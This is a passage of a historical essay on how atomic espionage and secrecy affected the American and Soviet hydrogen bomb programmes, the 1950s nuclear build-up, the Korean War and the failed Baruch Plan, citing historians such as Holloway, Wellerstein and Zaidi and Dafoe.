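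*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) uses a secret history that Bethe wrote in May 1952 to explain two faults in the classical Super. An atomic bomb was not hot enough to ignite pure deuterium. Adding tritium would help, because a mixture of the two fuses at a lower temperature. But in early 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that the weapon would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Tritium also decays, so half of any stock is gone in about twelve years.

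The other fault was more serious. Fermi and Ulam calculated that even if some of the deuterium ignited, the burning would probably die out, because the fuel would lose heat faster than new fusion reactions could replace it. Measurements the following year made the prospects look even worse. By the end of 1950, Bethe wrote, "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong".

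Ulam and Teller found the solution in early 1951, when Fuchs was already in prison. Ulam proposed putting the fusion fuel in a separate package and squeezing it with the force of an atomic bomb. Teller then suggested squeezing it with the bomb's radiation, which travels ahead of the blast. Strongly compressed fuel needs much less tritium and loses heat more slowly, so its burning can sustain itself. Nearly all later hydrogen bombs use this two-stage design.

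### The two Soviet groups

Soviet intelligence learned during the war that Teller was working on a hydrogen bomb, and in 1946 several Soviet scientists reported briefly that such a weapon was probably possible. They could do little more, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off and the Soviet Union did not yet have one.

Fuchs told his Soviet contact in London about the American research in 1947, and in 1948 he handed over a detailed account of the position reached at Teller's conference. Soviet officials circulated it among the country's leaders, who responded by setting up two groups to study the problem. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Yakov Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's material, while the group led by Igor Tamm, a theorist who later won a Nobel Prize, did not. Tamm's group included his former student Andrei Sakharov.

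Zeldovich's group worked on a version of the classical Super, which Soviet scientists called the Tube. It failed, as the American one had. Sakharov, who had not seen the intelligence, proposed instead to surround the core of an atomic bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel and squeeze all of it with ordinary explosives. His colleagues called this design the Sloika, after a layered Russian pastry, and English-speaking writers usually call it the layer cake. Teller had thought of a similar arrangement in 1946, but Holloway has found no sign that Sakharov knew of it.

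The group with the stolen design reached a dead end, and the first Soviet weapon to use fusion on a large scale came from the other group, which did not have the design. This supports Bethe's 1952 argument that if the Soviet Union had started from Fuchs's information, it must have run into the same failure, and Americans could "only be happy" that it had wasted the effort.

Teller disputed this at the time, replying that Bethe exaggerated the difference between the old design and the new one, and that Fuchs had worked on an early version of compression by radiation. Both men were also arguing about Oppenheimer. If Fuchs had given away something valuable, the people who had held back American work after 1946 had squandered a lead, but if the old design was a mistake, Oppenheimer had been right to doubt it.

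German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who wrote about the programme's history in the 1990s, also rated Fuchs's material more highly than Bethe did. He stressed that it contained the idea of compression by radiation and prompted the Soviet government to organise serious research.

Goncharov's point about the idea is true but matters little. Soviet physicists had Fuchs's description from 1948, and their first known sketch of a two-stage bomb dates from January 1954. Los Alamos had the same idea on file from 1946 but didn't see how to use it until 1951. Reading about a method for igniting the old design evidently did not lead either group quickly to the new one.

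His point about the government is stronger, and Bethe's argument does not refute it. Stalin's officials could not know in 1948 that the design was wrong, but they could see that the Americans were taking the weapon seriously, and they set up both groups on that evidence. Fuchs's report may therefore have led to Sakharov's assignment, although its content contributed nothing to his work.

### Beria and Truman's announcement

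In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists met at the Soviet weapons laboratory to discuss the hydrogen bomb. They decided that it was probably possible, though it would take a great deal of work, and recommended to Beria that the project go ahead. Beria was preoccupied with the coming test of the atomic bomb and did nothing, even for five months after the test succeeded.

According to Holloway, when American newspapers reported Truman's announcement, Beria immediately asked Kurchatov and others to draft the necessary decrees. Stalin received two of them on about 24 February 1950, one on the bomb and the other on producing materials for it, and signed both straight away. In a covering letter Beria warned that the weapon would be very difficult and expensive to build. He thought the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans were going to have it.

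Johnson sent Truman his request for an all-out American programme at almost the same time, because he feared that Fuchs had brought the Soviet Union much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had believed. In fact, the Soviet Union had two research groups, one of them working on a design that would fail, and its government was only then turning their research into a full project.

In October 1949 Oppenheimer told Alvarez that an American hydrogen bomb programme would probably cause the Soviet Union to start one too. Bethe opposed a public debate because he feared it would push the Soviet Union into a race. Both were partly right. Truman's announcement made Soviet research a state priority, but that research had been going on since 1948, and Soviet physicists had asked to expand it before the American debate began. Stalin would probably not have refused them for long.

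The atomic spies brought the first Soviet test forward, the test led to Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, and his decision led to Stalin's. If the test had come in 1950 or 1951 instead, both hydrogen bomb programmes would probably have grown more slowly at first.

Both governments would probably still have committed themselves to the weapon, at most a year or two later than they did. Los Alamos was already planning a small fusion experiment for its 1951 tests, so the subject would have come up again. The Korean War also led reluctant scientists such as Bethe to help, and it might have persuaded a reluctant president too, though the war might not have happened without a Soviet atomic bomb.

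### How the Soviet Union found the working design

The main tests show how close the two countries were. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, or about fifty Nagasaki bombs.

| Date | Country | Test | Design | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | Two-stage | More than 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s (Joe-4) | Layer cake | 0.4 megatons |
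| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | Two-stage | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | Two-stage | 1.6 megatons |

(The transcript of Holloway's interview gives Bravo's yield as 50 megatons, probably a mishearing of "fifteen".)

Mike showed that the American idea worked, but it was not a usable weapon. It weighed about 80 tons, much of which was equipment for keeping the deuterium liquid. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1953 weighed about 4.5 tons and could fit in an aircraft. A few days before that test, Georgy Malenkov, the new Soviet premier, had declared that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, and it looked for a while as if the Soviet Union might be ahead.

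Bethe and three other physicists examined the fallout and concluded that Malenkov's bomb was not a two-stage weapon. About 80 percent of its energy came from fission, and Bethe later called it "a big boosted fission weapon". American writers have often refused to count it as a true hydrogen bomb for this reason. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, point out that Mike got about the same share of its energy from fission. They also cite J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and was willing to call the Soviet device a hydrogen bomb.

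The layer cake's main weakness was that it could not be scaled up to much higher yields, because ordinary explosives cannot compress a large mass of fuel hard enough. By mid-1954 Soviet designers could see that a version small enough to deliver would be limited to between half a megaton and one megaton unless they used a lot of expensive tritium. But in November 1955, only two years after testing the layer cake, they tested a two-stage bomb, deliberately set to explode at half its full power.

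This was so quick that many Americans suspected another theft. Hirsch and Mathews suggested in 1990 that Soviet scientists had learned the secret from the fallout of the Mike test. The mixture of isotopes in the debris would have shown that the fuel had been very strongly compressed, and a capable physicist could have deduced the design from that. Bethe agreed, and thought Soviet scientists would have needed about three years to analyse the debris and build their own bomb. In 2008 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two Americans with long experience of nuclear weapons, proposed instead that an unidentified spy at Los Alamos had given the design away. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

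The theory that Soviet scientists learned the hydrogen bomb's design from American fallout was reasonable in 1990, but Soviet documents published since then count against it. After the Mike test, Soviet officials did not know the yield and told Malenkov only that the explosion had probably been thermonuclear, or partly so. By the time of the Bravo test, the Soviets had aircraft collecting debris over China and the Soviet Union, and could tell that the Americans had used fusion. Holloway says they did not work out the design from the debris.

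Wellerstein and Geist find no sign of a spy in the documents either. They conclude that the information Soviet scientists received from espionage was of limited value and produced neither the layer cake nor the two-stage bomb. They also point out that the security services have never said that spies supplied the invention that made Sakharov's name, though they would have had every reason to reveal it once he became the country's most famous dissident. This silence is weaker evidence than the documents, because officials might have kept quiet to protect a source, as they did for decades with other spies.

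The same documents suggest where the idea came from. In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov wrote a short memo with a sketch of a heavy box containing an atomic bomb at one end, a shield in the middle and what looks like a layer cake at the other. After years of trying to squeeze the layer cake with explosives, they had apparently thought of squeezing it with an atomic bomb. Wellerstein and Geist think that Soviet designers at first imagined using the shock of the explosion and only later its radiation, the same order that Ulam and Teller had followed.

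Holloway gives more weight to the Americans. He thinks the power of the Bravo test in the spring of 1954 led Soviet physicists to the two-stage design. The memo predates Bravo by two months, so the test cannot have given them the idea. It could still have convinced them that the idea was worth pursuing, because the explosion was far larger than any a layer cake could produce.

In early November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials wrote to Nikita Khrushchev and the rest of the party leadership about a date for testing their new principle. They said they did not know whether the Americans had found it too, but thought they had, judging by the size of the American explosions.

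## Did an earlier Soviet bomb cause the build-up of the 1950s?

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States had fewer than 200. By the end of 1955 the United States had about 2,400 and the Soviet Union had about 200. If the Soviet test set off this growth, the spies are partly responsible for it, because they probably brought the test forward by one to two years.

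| End of year | United States | Added that year | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 37 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 120 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 129 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 139 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 403 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 328 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 534 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 719 | 200 |

These are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who kept the best-known public count of nuclear weapons for many years. Wikipedia's *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* has the same numbers for 1950 and 1955. The American figures are much firmer than the Soviet ones, and Kristensen and Norris warn in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) that secrecy still hides the exact totals. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* reproduces an older American series with higher figures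 of 110 bombs in 1948, 235 in 1949 and 369 in 1950. In both series the stockpile at least doubled in 1949 and grew by a smaller percentage in 1950.

The United States added 120 bombs in 1949, 129 in 1950 and 139 in 1951, so the Soviet test had no visible effect on the stockpile until annual additions jumped in 1952. The test may still have contributed to that jump, because a plant approved in late 1949 could not produce much before 1952. For the same reason, the bombs added in 1950 and 1951 came almost entirely from earlier decisions.

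### Growth already under way

American military planners wanted hundreds of bombs long before they had a nuclear-armed opponent. In September 1945, a month after Nagasaki, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. The stockpile did not reach 466 until about the beginning of 1952.

For the first few years, the United States could not come close to meeting such requests, because the Hanford reactors had operating problems and Los Alamos still built bombs more or less by hand. According to Wellerstein (2026), enlarging and improving the stockpile took most of the available resources and attention for several years after the war, while the hydrogen bomb remained a long-term project.

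Better designs removed part of the shortage. In April and May 1948 the United States tested two improvements in the Pacific. One, called levitation, left a gap around the core so that the heavy metal shell outside it could gather speed before striking it. The other, a composite core, combined plutonium with enriched uranium, which let the designers use what Oak Ridge was producing. Norris, Cochran and Arkin report that levitation raised the yield by 75 percent for the same amount of fissile material. Both improvements went into the Mark 4, the first mass-produced atomic bomb, which factories began making in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. In May 1948 Los Alamos had also started work on a lighter bomb for battlefield use, but it did not enter the stockpile until May 1952.

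The government was expanding its plants too. History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), written for the Department of Energy, reports that a study in early 1949 found that the two gaseous diffusion plants at Oak Ridge could not meet the military's requirements, and that the Atomic Energy Commission approved a third, K-29, in March. In May the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that they needed far more bombs than even the enlarged system could supply.

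That demand led to *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, a letter sent in July 1949. In it, Truman described a coming proposal for a "sharp acceleration" of the atomic programme. The new plants would cost at least $300 million to build and another $60 million a year to run, and the military wanted to reach its new targets by January 1956. Truman was wary, and asked whether the existing programme was adequate, whether the budget could stand the expense, what other defence spending he might cut to pay for it, and how other countries would react to such a visible expansion. He gave these questions to a committee of Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, who later advised him on the hydrogen bomb.

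### What Truman approved after the test

The committee's staff had already drafted a report in favour of expansion when news of the Soviet test arrived. On 14 September 1949, when most of Washington still did not know about the test, the commissioners discussed the draft, which contained one cryptic reference to the Soviet achievement. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the conclusion that more bombs would serve national security came from the Defense Department alone, and neither the State Department nor the commission had seen the evidence for it.

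Truman approved the expansion on 19 October. It included a fourth diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, K-31, costing up to $350 million, and the waterworks for a recently completed reactor at Hanford. He refused to immediately ask Congress for extra money, partly because a last-minute request would make the government's reaction to the Soviet test look bigger than it was. The commission had to begin with $30 million from its existing budget.

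The test probably made approval easier. In July Truman had asked hard questions about the cost, and after September few people in Washington wanted to argue for fewer bombs. Even the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb wanted more fissile material. The General Advisory Committee (1949) told Lilienthal that they were "not satisfied" with the scale of production in the same report that rejected a crash programme for the new weapon. Still, the test didn't create the plan, and Truman might well have approved most of it anyway. Senator McMahon had written to Johnson in July that strategic bombing with atomic weapons was the country's first line of defence, and that it could therefore never have enough of them.

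The later expansions were much larger, and their reasons were different.

| Approved | Main additions | Reason at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1949 | K-29 diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | Existing plants could not meet military requirements |
| October 1949 | K-31 diffusion plant, Oak Ridge; waterworks at Hanford | Higher requirements that the Joint Chiefs set before the Soviet test |
| First half of 1950 | Two heavy-water reactors, later built at Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium for the hydrogen bomb |
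| October 1950 | Diffusion plants at Paducah, Kentucky | Korean War and fear of losing the atomic lead |
| 1952 | Diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio; two large reactors at Hanford | Still higher military requirements during the war |

The Savannah River reactors are the clearest example of plants built because of the Soviet test. The commission began planning them in February 1950, just after Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, to make tritium without interrupting plutonium production at Hanford. It asked for reactors that could switch to plutonium, and they later made material for ordinary atomic bombs too. But the plan was for two reactors until the summer, when it grew to four, and then to six in September 1950, after war had broken out in Korea. The commission eventually built five.

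The war also led to the Paducah plants. On 8 August 1950, six weeks after the North Korean invasion, the National Security Council asked how far the country could increase its production of fissile material. A joint group of officials started from a proposed doubling of capacity, and Truman approved the programme on 9 October. The officials choosing a site considered only land the government already owned, because they thought this would save six months. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Major Activities in Atomic Energy Programs, July-December 1951* shows that atomic plants accounted for 3 percent of the country's construction spending in the second half of 1951.

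By 1953, when the first Savannah River reactor started, the commission already realised that it had built too much capacity. History Associates attribute the excess to the two waves of expansion between 1950 and 1952. President Eisenhower wanted to cut the defence budget but closed very little of this capacity. He relied on atomic weapons as a cheaper substitute for large armies, and the stockpile kept growing, reaching more than 18,000 weapons by 1960.

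### NSC-68

On 31 January 1950, along with his order on the hydrogen bomb, Truman told Acheson and Johnson to re-examine American strategy as a whole. A group under Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote the resulting secret paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (April 1950). *NSC 68* called for a rapid build-up of American and allied forces of every kind.

The Soviet bomb was the official reason for the review. In his directive, Truman asked for a new look at American aims in light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". Nitze's group replied that the Soviet threat had the same character as in November 1948, when Truman approved the previous statement of policy, but was "more immediate than had previously been estimated".

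NSC 68 argued that American atomic bombs were probably enough to deter a direct Soviet attack in 1950, but that by 1954 the Soviet Union might be able to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. The argument depended on that date. NSC 68 expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by then, not far above the later estimate of 150, although for mid-1950 it assumed 10 to 20 when the real number was probably below five. Once both countries could devastate each other, it argued, American bombs would no longer make up for weak armies in Europe and Asia. It concluded that the United States needed more atomic bombs and, even more urgently, needed to depend on them less.

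The timing of the Soviet test clearly mattered to this reasoning. If the test had come in 1951, Nitze's group would have put the year of danger at perhaps 1956, and the case for hurrying would have been weaker. But the test was not their only reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* (2004) also points to the Berlin blockade, Soviet control of Eastern Europe and Mao Zedong's victory in China. Acheson later wrote that the purpose of the group's paper was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of senior officials. Because it was written to alarm people, the paper is a poor guide to how much each event mattered, and its drafters had an obvious interest in emphasizing the newest one.

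NSC 68 also had little effect for some months. It left out the cost, which Nitze's group privately put at about $40 billion a year, roughly three times the existing defence budget. Truman sent the paper back for estimates, and in May he told reporters that the next year's defence budget would be smaller. He did not adopt the paper's conclusions as policy until 30 September 1950, three months into the Korean War.

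### Did the bomb help to start the Korean War?

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 with Stalin's permission, Soviet weapons and a plan that Soviet officers had helped write. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue in *Spies* (2009) that having the atomic bomb made Stalin more willing to permit the invasion. If they are right, the spies affected the American build-up much more through the Korean War than through anything Truman did in the autumn of 1949.

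Soviet documents that Russia released in the 1990s show how Stalin's answer to Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, changed. In March 1949 Kim asked for support for an attack on the South. Stalin refused because American troops were still there, the North's army was not strong enough, and he had an agreement with the United States on the dividing line. The last American combat troops left at the end of June. Kim asked again in September, and on 24 September the Soviet leadership refused again, telling him that his army was unprepared and that a long war would give the Americans a reason to intervene.

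Stalin refused even though American troops had left and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb almost four weeks earlier. Truman had publicly announced the test the day before the refusal.

Stalin had changed his mind by 30 January 1950, when he cabled his ambassador in North Korea that he was ready to help Kim. Since his earlier answer, Mao had proclaimed the People's Republic of China, and the United States had let its ally there lose without sending troops. Mao's victory also freed tens of thousands of Korean soldiers who had fought in his army. In a speech on 12 January, Acheson had left South Korea outside the line that the United States would defend in Asia. In February Stalin signed an alliance with China, which gave him an ally that could rescue Kim in his place if the war went badly.

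Haynes and his colleagues do have one piece of direct evidence. Evgeny Bajanov, a Russian scholar who worked with the presidential archive, quoted a Communist Party record of Stalin's talks with Kim in April 1950. In it Stalin says that the international situation has improved. He cites China first, and then a mood in the United States against interfering, which he says the Soviet atomic bomb has strengthened. So Stalin did count the bomb's effect on the Americans among his reasons.

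The bomb was probably one of Stalin's lesser reasons for approving the North Korean invasion of the South. In June 1950 he had fewer than five bombs, against more than 200 American ones, and no bomber that could reach most American cities and return. His precautions also suggest that he did not trust these bombs to hold off the United States. He made his approval depend on Mao's agreement, warned Kim not to expect Soviet troops, and kept Soviet advisers away from the front so that the Americans would not capture any.

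Stalin's refusal in September shows that the bomb was not enough to make him approve the invasion, but not that he would have approved without it. He may have needed some months to see how Washington would react to the test. But the other changes were larger, and all would have happened without a Soviet bomb. If the spies had saved no time and the first test had still been a year away, Stalin would probably have given Kim the same answer in 1950. There is perhaps a one in four or five chance that he would have waited, and that matters a good deal because the war had such large effects.

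### What the war did to American spending

The United States spent about $14 billion on defence in the fiscal year that ended in June 1950, five days after the invasion of South Korea. It spent $24 billion the next year, $46 billion the year after and $53 billion in the year to June 1953. Defence spending rose from about 5 percent of the economy to about 14 percent. It fell after the armistice of July 1953, but only to about $43 billion in 1955, three times the pre-war level.

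Truman spent much of the money on measures unrelated to Korea, largely along the lines of NSC-68. He sent four more divisions to Europe, enlarged the Air Force and paid for allied rearmament. The Soviet bomb had helped to produce that plan, and the war persuaded Congress to pay for it. Without the plan, Truman might have fought in Korea and then cut his forces again, as the United States had done after earlier wars. If the war had not happened, he would probably still have spent somewhat more than $14 billion, since few people in the government thought the existing budget adequate after the Soviet test, but there is no sign that he would have tripled the budget.

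### Did a second nuclear power make war less likely?

Theodore Hall, a spy, and Andrei Sakharov, a designer of hydrogen bombs, both helped the Soviet Union acquire nuclear weapons and thought they had made the world safer. In a statement to two journalists in the 1990s, Hall said that at nineteen he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb, especially if a depression followed the war. He added that if history had not changed course, the United States might have dropped atomic bombs on China in 1949 or the early 1950s, and that he accepted the charge of having helped to prevent this. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had regarded their work on the hydrogen bomb as essential to a balance between the Soviet Union and the United States.

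Events before August 1949 give Hall's argument little support. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and used none in war after Nagasaki. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning and supplied the city by air. He also didn't attack China to stop the Communists from winning in 1949, though the American monopoly lasted for most of that year. But he had very few bombs for most of the monopoly, and having 400 might have tempted him or a successor more.

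Hall has a better case for the winter of 1950–51. In November 1950 a large Chinese army drove the American forces out of North Korea. On the 30th Truman told reporters that the government had always actively considered using the bomb, and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, hurried to Washington to argue against it. In April 1951 Truman transferred nine atomic bombs to the Air Force for a possible attack on bases in China. If the first Soviet test had been delayed by one year, to August 1950, it would still have come before this crisis. A two-year delay would have preserved the American monopoly throughout it.

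The Soviet bomb was one of several things that kept Truman from using atomic bombs in Korea. His allies objected, the mountains offered few good targets, and his generals wanted to save the bombs for a war in Europe. The generals also feared that Soviet aircraft would attack the crowded port of Pusan and the American airfields in Japan, and a few atomic bombs would have made such attacks far worse. But Stalin also had a large air force in the Far East and an army that could overrun much of Western Europe, and both had deterred the Americans before 1949. Truman would probably have refrained even without a Soviet bomb, though he would have had less reason to.

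Hall and Haynes can both be partly right about the Korean War, because the Soviet bomb could have made Stalin slightly more willing to let it begin and Truman slightly less willing to let it spread. More than two million people died in the war, so the first effect could have led to a great many deaths, and the second could have prevented even more. Both effects look small on the evidence, and nobody can measure them well enough to say which was larger.

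Sakharov's argument applies to a later period, since neither 5 Soviet bombs against 299 American ones nor 200 against 2,422 amounted to a balance. Nitze's group also doubted that a real balance would be safe. They thought two large arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war", because each side could gain so much by striking first. The long peace between the two countries after 1955 supports Sakharov's view over theirs, although several crises came close to ending it. But even if Sakharov was right about the balance, his argument doesn't justify reaching the first Soviet test a year or two sooner, because the Soviet Union would have had a large arsenal by the 1960s even without Fuchs and Hall.

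### What one or two years could have changed

A simple calculation shows roughly how much an earlier Soviet test could have added to the American stockpile. If everything the United States did after August 1949 was a reaction to the test, a later test would have delayed all of it equally. On that assumption, a one-year delay would have left the United States with about 1,700 bombs at the end of 1955, the number it actually had a year earlier and 30 percent fewer than it actually had by then. A two-year delay would have left it with about 1,170, roughly half the actual number.

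The difference was probably much smaller. The new designs, K-29 and the plan for K-31 all came before the test. If the Korean War had still begun in June 1950, Truman would have had most of the same reasons to build at Paducah and Portsmouth, and the military would have asked for as many bombs as the plants could make. He would probably have started the Savannah River reactors later and ordered fewer of them at first. On those assumptions, a later test would have made the 1955 stockpile perhaps a tenth smaller. It would have cut defence spending in 1951 and 1952 by somewhat more, because Nitze's plan would not have been ready when the war began.

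If Stalin would have refused Kim without a bomb, the earlier bomb had a far greater effect. Without it, the American arsenal would still have grown to several times its 1949 size, but the government is unlikely to have quadrupled its defence spending in three years, and the 1955 stockpile might have been closer to 1,000 weapons than to 2,400. This case is less likely, but it is the only one in which the spies had a large effect on the build-up.

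The Soviet stockpile probably depended even less on the spies by the mid-1950s. If the spies mainly saved design time, the production reactor would have kept making plutonium while the designers worked on implosion without that help. Soviet factories could then have turned the stored plutonium into bombs soon after a first test in 1950 or 1951. By 1955 the Soviet Union might have had nearly as many bombs as the 200 it actually had.

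## Did spying and secrecy change the number of nuclear powers?

Stolen secrets add a nuclear power only if the country would otherwise have lacked the will or the means to finish a bomb. If it would have succeeded anyway, they only help it finish sooner. Pakistan comes closer to the first case than the Soviet Union does. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch engineering firm, took designs for uranium centrifuges back to Pakistan, along with the names of companies that sold the parts. Pakistan had little industry capable of developing centrifuges on its own, and without the designs it might have needed decades or given up.

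Stalin wanted a bomb and could pay for one, even in a ruined country, because he was ready to take the money from everything else. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to control the bomb, note that Soviet economic output in 1946 alone was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The idea of building a bomb did not depend on the Americans either. As Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Britain and the Soviet Union also decided during the war to start projects, and Germany in effect decided against one.

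Most historians think the spies hastened the Soviet bomb but did not change the number of nuclear powers. Even Haynes's view that they made the project much faster and cheaper implies that the Soviets would have built a bomb without them.

A delay could still have changed the number of nuclear powers if something had stopped the Soviet project in the meantime. Stalin's death would hardly have done so, because even a three-year delay would have put the first test in August 1952, before he died in March 1953.

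An American attack is a more serious possibility. Several generals and well-known writers wanted to use force before the monopoly ended. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless Moscow accepted international control. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a friend of peace movements, also wanted Washington to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think Truman held back partly because the public was tired of war. If the monopoly had lasted another year or two, the advocates of attack would have had more time, and the United States would have had several hundred bombs. But Truman showed no interest. In August 1950, when the Soviet Union still had little ability to strike back at America, his Navy Secretary called publicly for a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech.

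### The spy scare of 1946

Exposing spies could affect the number of nuclear powers in other ways. The first big spy story broke in 1946, while Congress was deciding how much atomic knowledge the United States would share and the United Nations was discussing whether any country should have atomic bombs at all.

Igor Gouzenko, the cipher clerk who exposed Allan Nunn May, had worked at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa since June 1943. He and his wife decided to defect when he heard he was being sent back to Moscow. On 5 September 1945, three days after Japan's formal surrender, he walked out with 109 documents. The Canadian government told the FBI within a week but kept the case from the public until February 1946. The Canadian police eventually arrested 21 people, and the courts convicted 11. Nunn May confessed in London in February 1946, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison that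 May.

Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013) says that Groves leaked the story of Soviet spying in Canada to the press. Zaidi and Dafoe are less certain and name the FBI and the Justice Department as other possible sources. Groves did have a motive, because he disliked the atomic energy bill then before the Senate. He was not very worried about the spies, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) also reports that the spying revealed nothing directly relevant to weapons design.

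So the public was alarmed by the less important spies. The first strong sign of the more important ones came in December 1946, when Meredith Gardner, an Army codebreaker, found a list of Los Alamos scientists in a Soviet cable from 1944. The Army kept his discovery secret. The Canadian police had come close to finding Fuchs. His name was in the address book of one of their suspects, the mathematician Israel Halperin, who was later acquitted, but nobody followed it up.

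The case did harm Soviet intelligence. Beria warned his officers abroad that the defection had "very greatly complicated our work in the American countries", according to a book extract on the website CrimeReads. But by then the description of the Nagasaki bomb was already in Moscow.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Groves and the Army had expected Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which their lawyers had helped draft in the last weeks of the war. It would have given military officers a large part in running atomic energy. Many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against it, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. According to Wellerstein, McMahon's first version contained no secrecy provisions. Gosling reports that Groves opposed it partly for its weak security.

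McMahon changed his position after the spy scare. In April 1946 his committee gave the military a formal liaison role and added a category called "restricted data", which made almost any information about atomic weapons or fissile material secret from the moment it existed until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. The House then required FBI checks on everyone with access to such data and made death the new maximum penalty for betraying it. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

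The spy scare changed the secrecy rules more than it changed who was in charge. News of the spies increased support for military control, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, but the civilian commission survived. By then the scientists were exhausted and mainly wanted a law that kept the Army from running everything, so they hardly opposed the new secrecy clauses.

Congress would probably have added some secrecy even without the Gouzenko case. Groves was already demanding it. In a September 1945 poll, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have one. But the law might have been milder. The May-Johnson bill would have let the commission classify documents much as the Army and Navy did. Wellerstein considers the special system Congress adopted instead much worse, because it makes everything in the field secret by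 default.

### The Baruch Plan

An agreement on international control could have left the world with no nuclear powers. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a proposal that Oppenheimer had largely drafted. Under the proposal, a United Nations authority would control the world's uranium and inspect every plant that used much of it. Countries could use atomic energy for peaceful purposes but could not make bombs.

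Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto, and he wanted the United States to keep its bombs until the controls were working. He presented his proposals to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning atomic weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, quotes him as later saying that Moscow could not accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". At the end of December the UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

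The spy scare hurt the American side of this effort. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a major drop in support for international control among the public and officials. Some scientists also became more cautious when they heard rumours that a congressional committee planned to investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. Historians disagree about the effect on policy. Katherine Sibley argues that the discovery of atomic espionage undermined American trust in the Soviet Union, while Gregg Herken argues the opposite.

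The order of events favours Herken's view. The Acheson-Lilienthal proposal came out a month after the spy story and Baruch's speech four months after it, so the scare did not stop the United States from making an offer, though it may have made the offer harsher. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and they were harder to please after February 1946. But a gentler negotiator would have faced the same basic problem. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed where the Soviet plants were, so that American bombers could target them. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and that removing one would not have saved the plan.

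Stalin was one of those causes. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by Holloway, goes through cables that Stalin exchanged with his foreign minister, Molotov, in late 1946. Both men followed the talks closely, and on 9 November Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. A month earlier the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, one of the delegation's scientific advisers, had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. Holloway thinks Stalin mainly wanted a respectable alternative to Baruch's plan, so that the Americans would gain no political advantage from their monopoly. Meanwhile the bomb project went ahead at full speed, and Kurchatov started his first reactor in the last week of the negotiations.

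Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. That is a late memory from a loyal diplomat, but it fits what Stalin did after Hiroshima. Holloway gradually came to the same view. He told the museum that he began his research sympathizing with the physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, but no longer shared Bohr's hopes when he finished. He still thinks that frankness in 1945 might have spared the two countries some bitterness. The two governments did not discuss the substance of the matter between Hiroshima and June 1946.

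The spying may also have made Stalin a little less willing to agree, since he had a working design and knew how few bombs the Americans had. But there is no good evidence that he would have agreed otherwise. The chance of an agreement was already very small, so the scandal of 1946 could have reduced it only slightly.

### Why Britain built its own bomb

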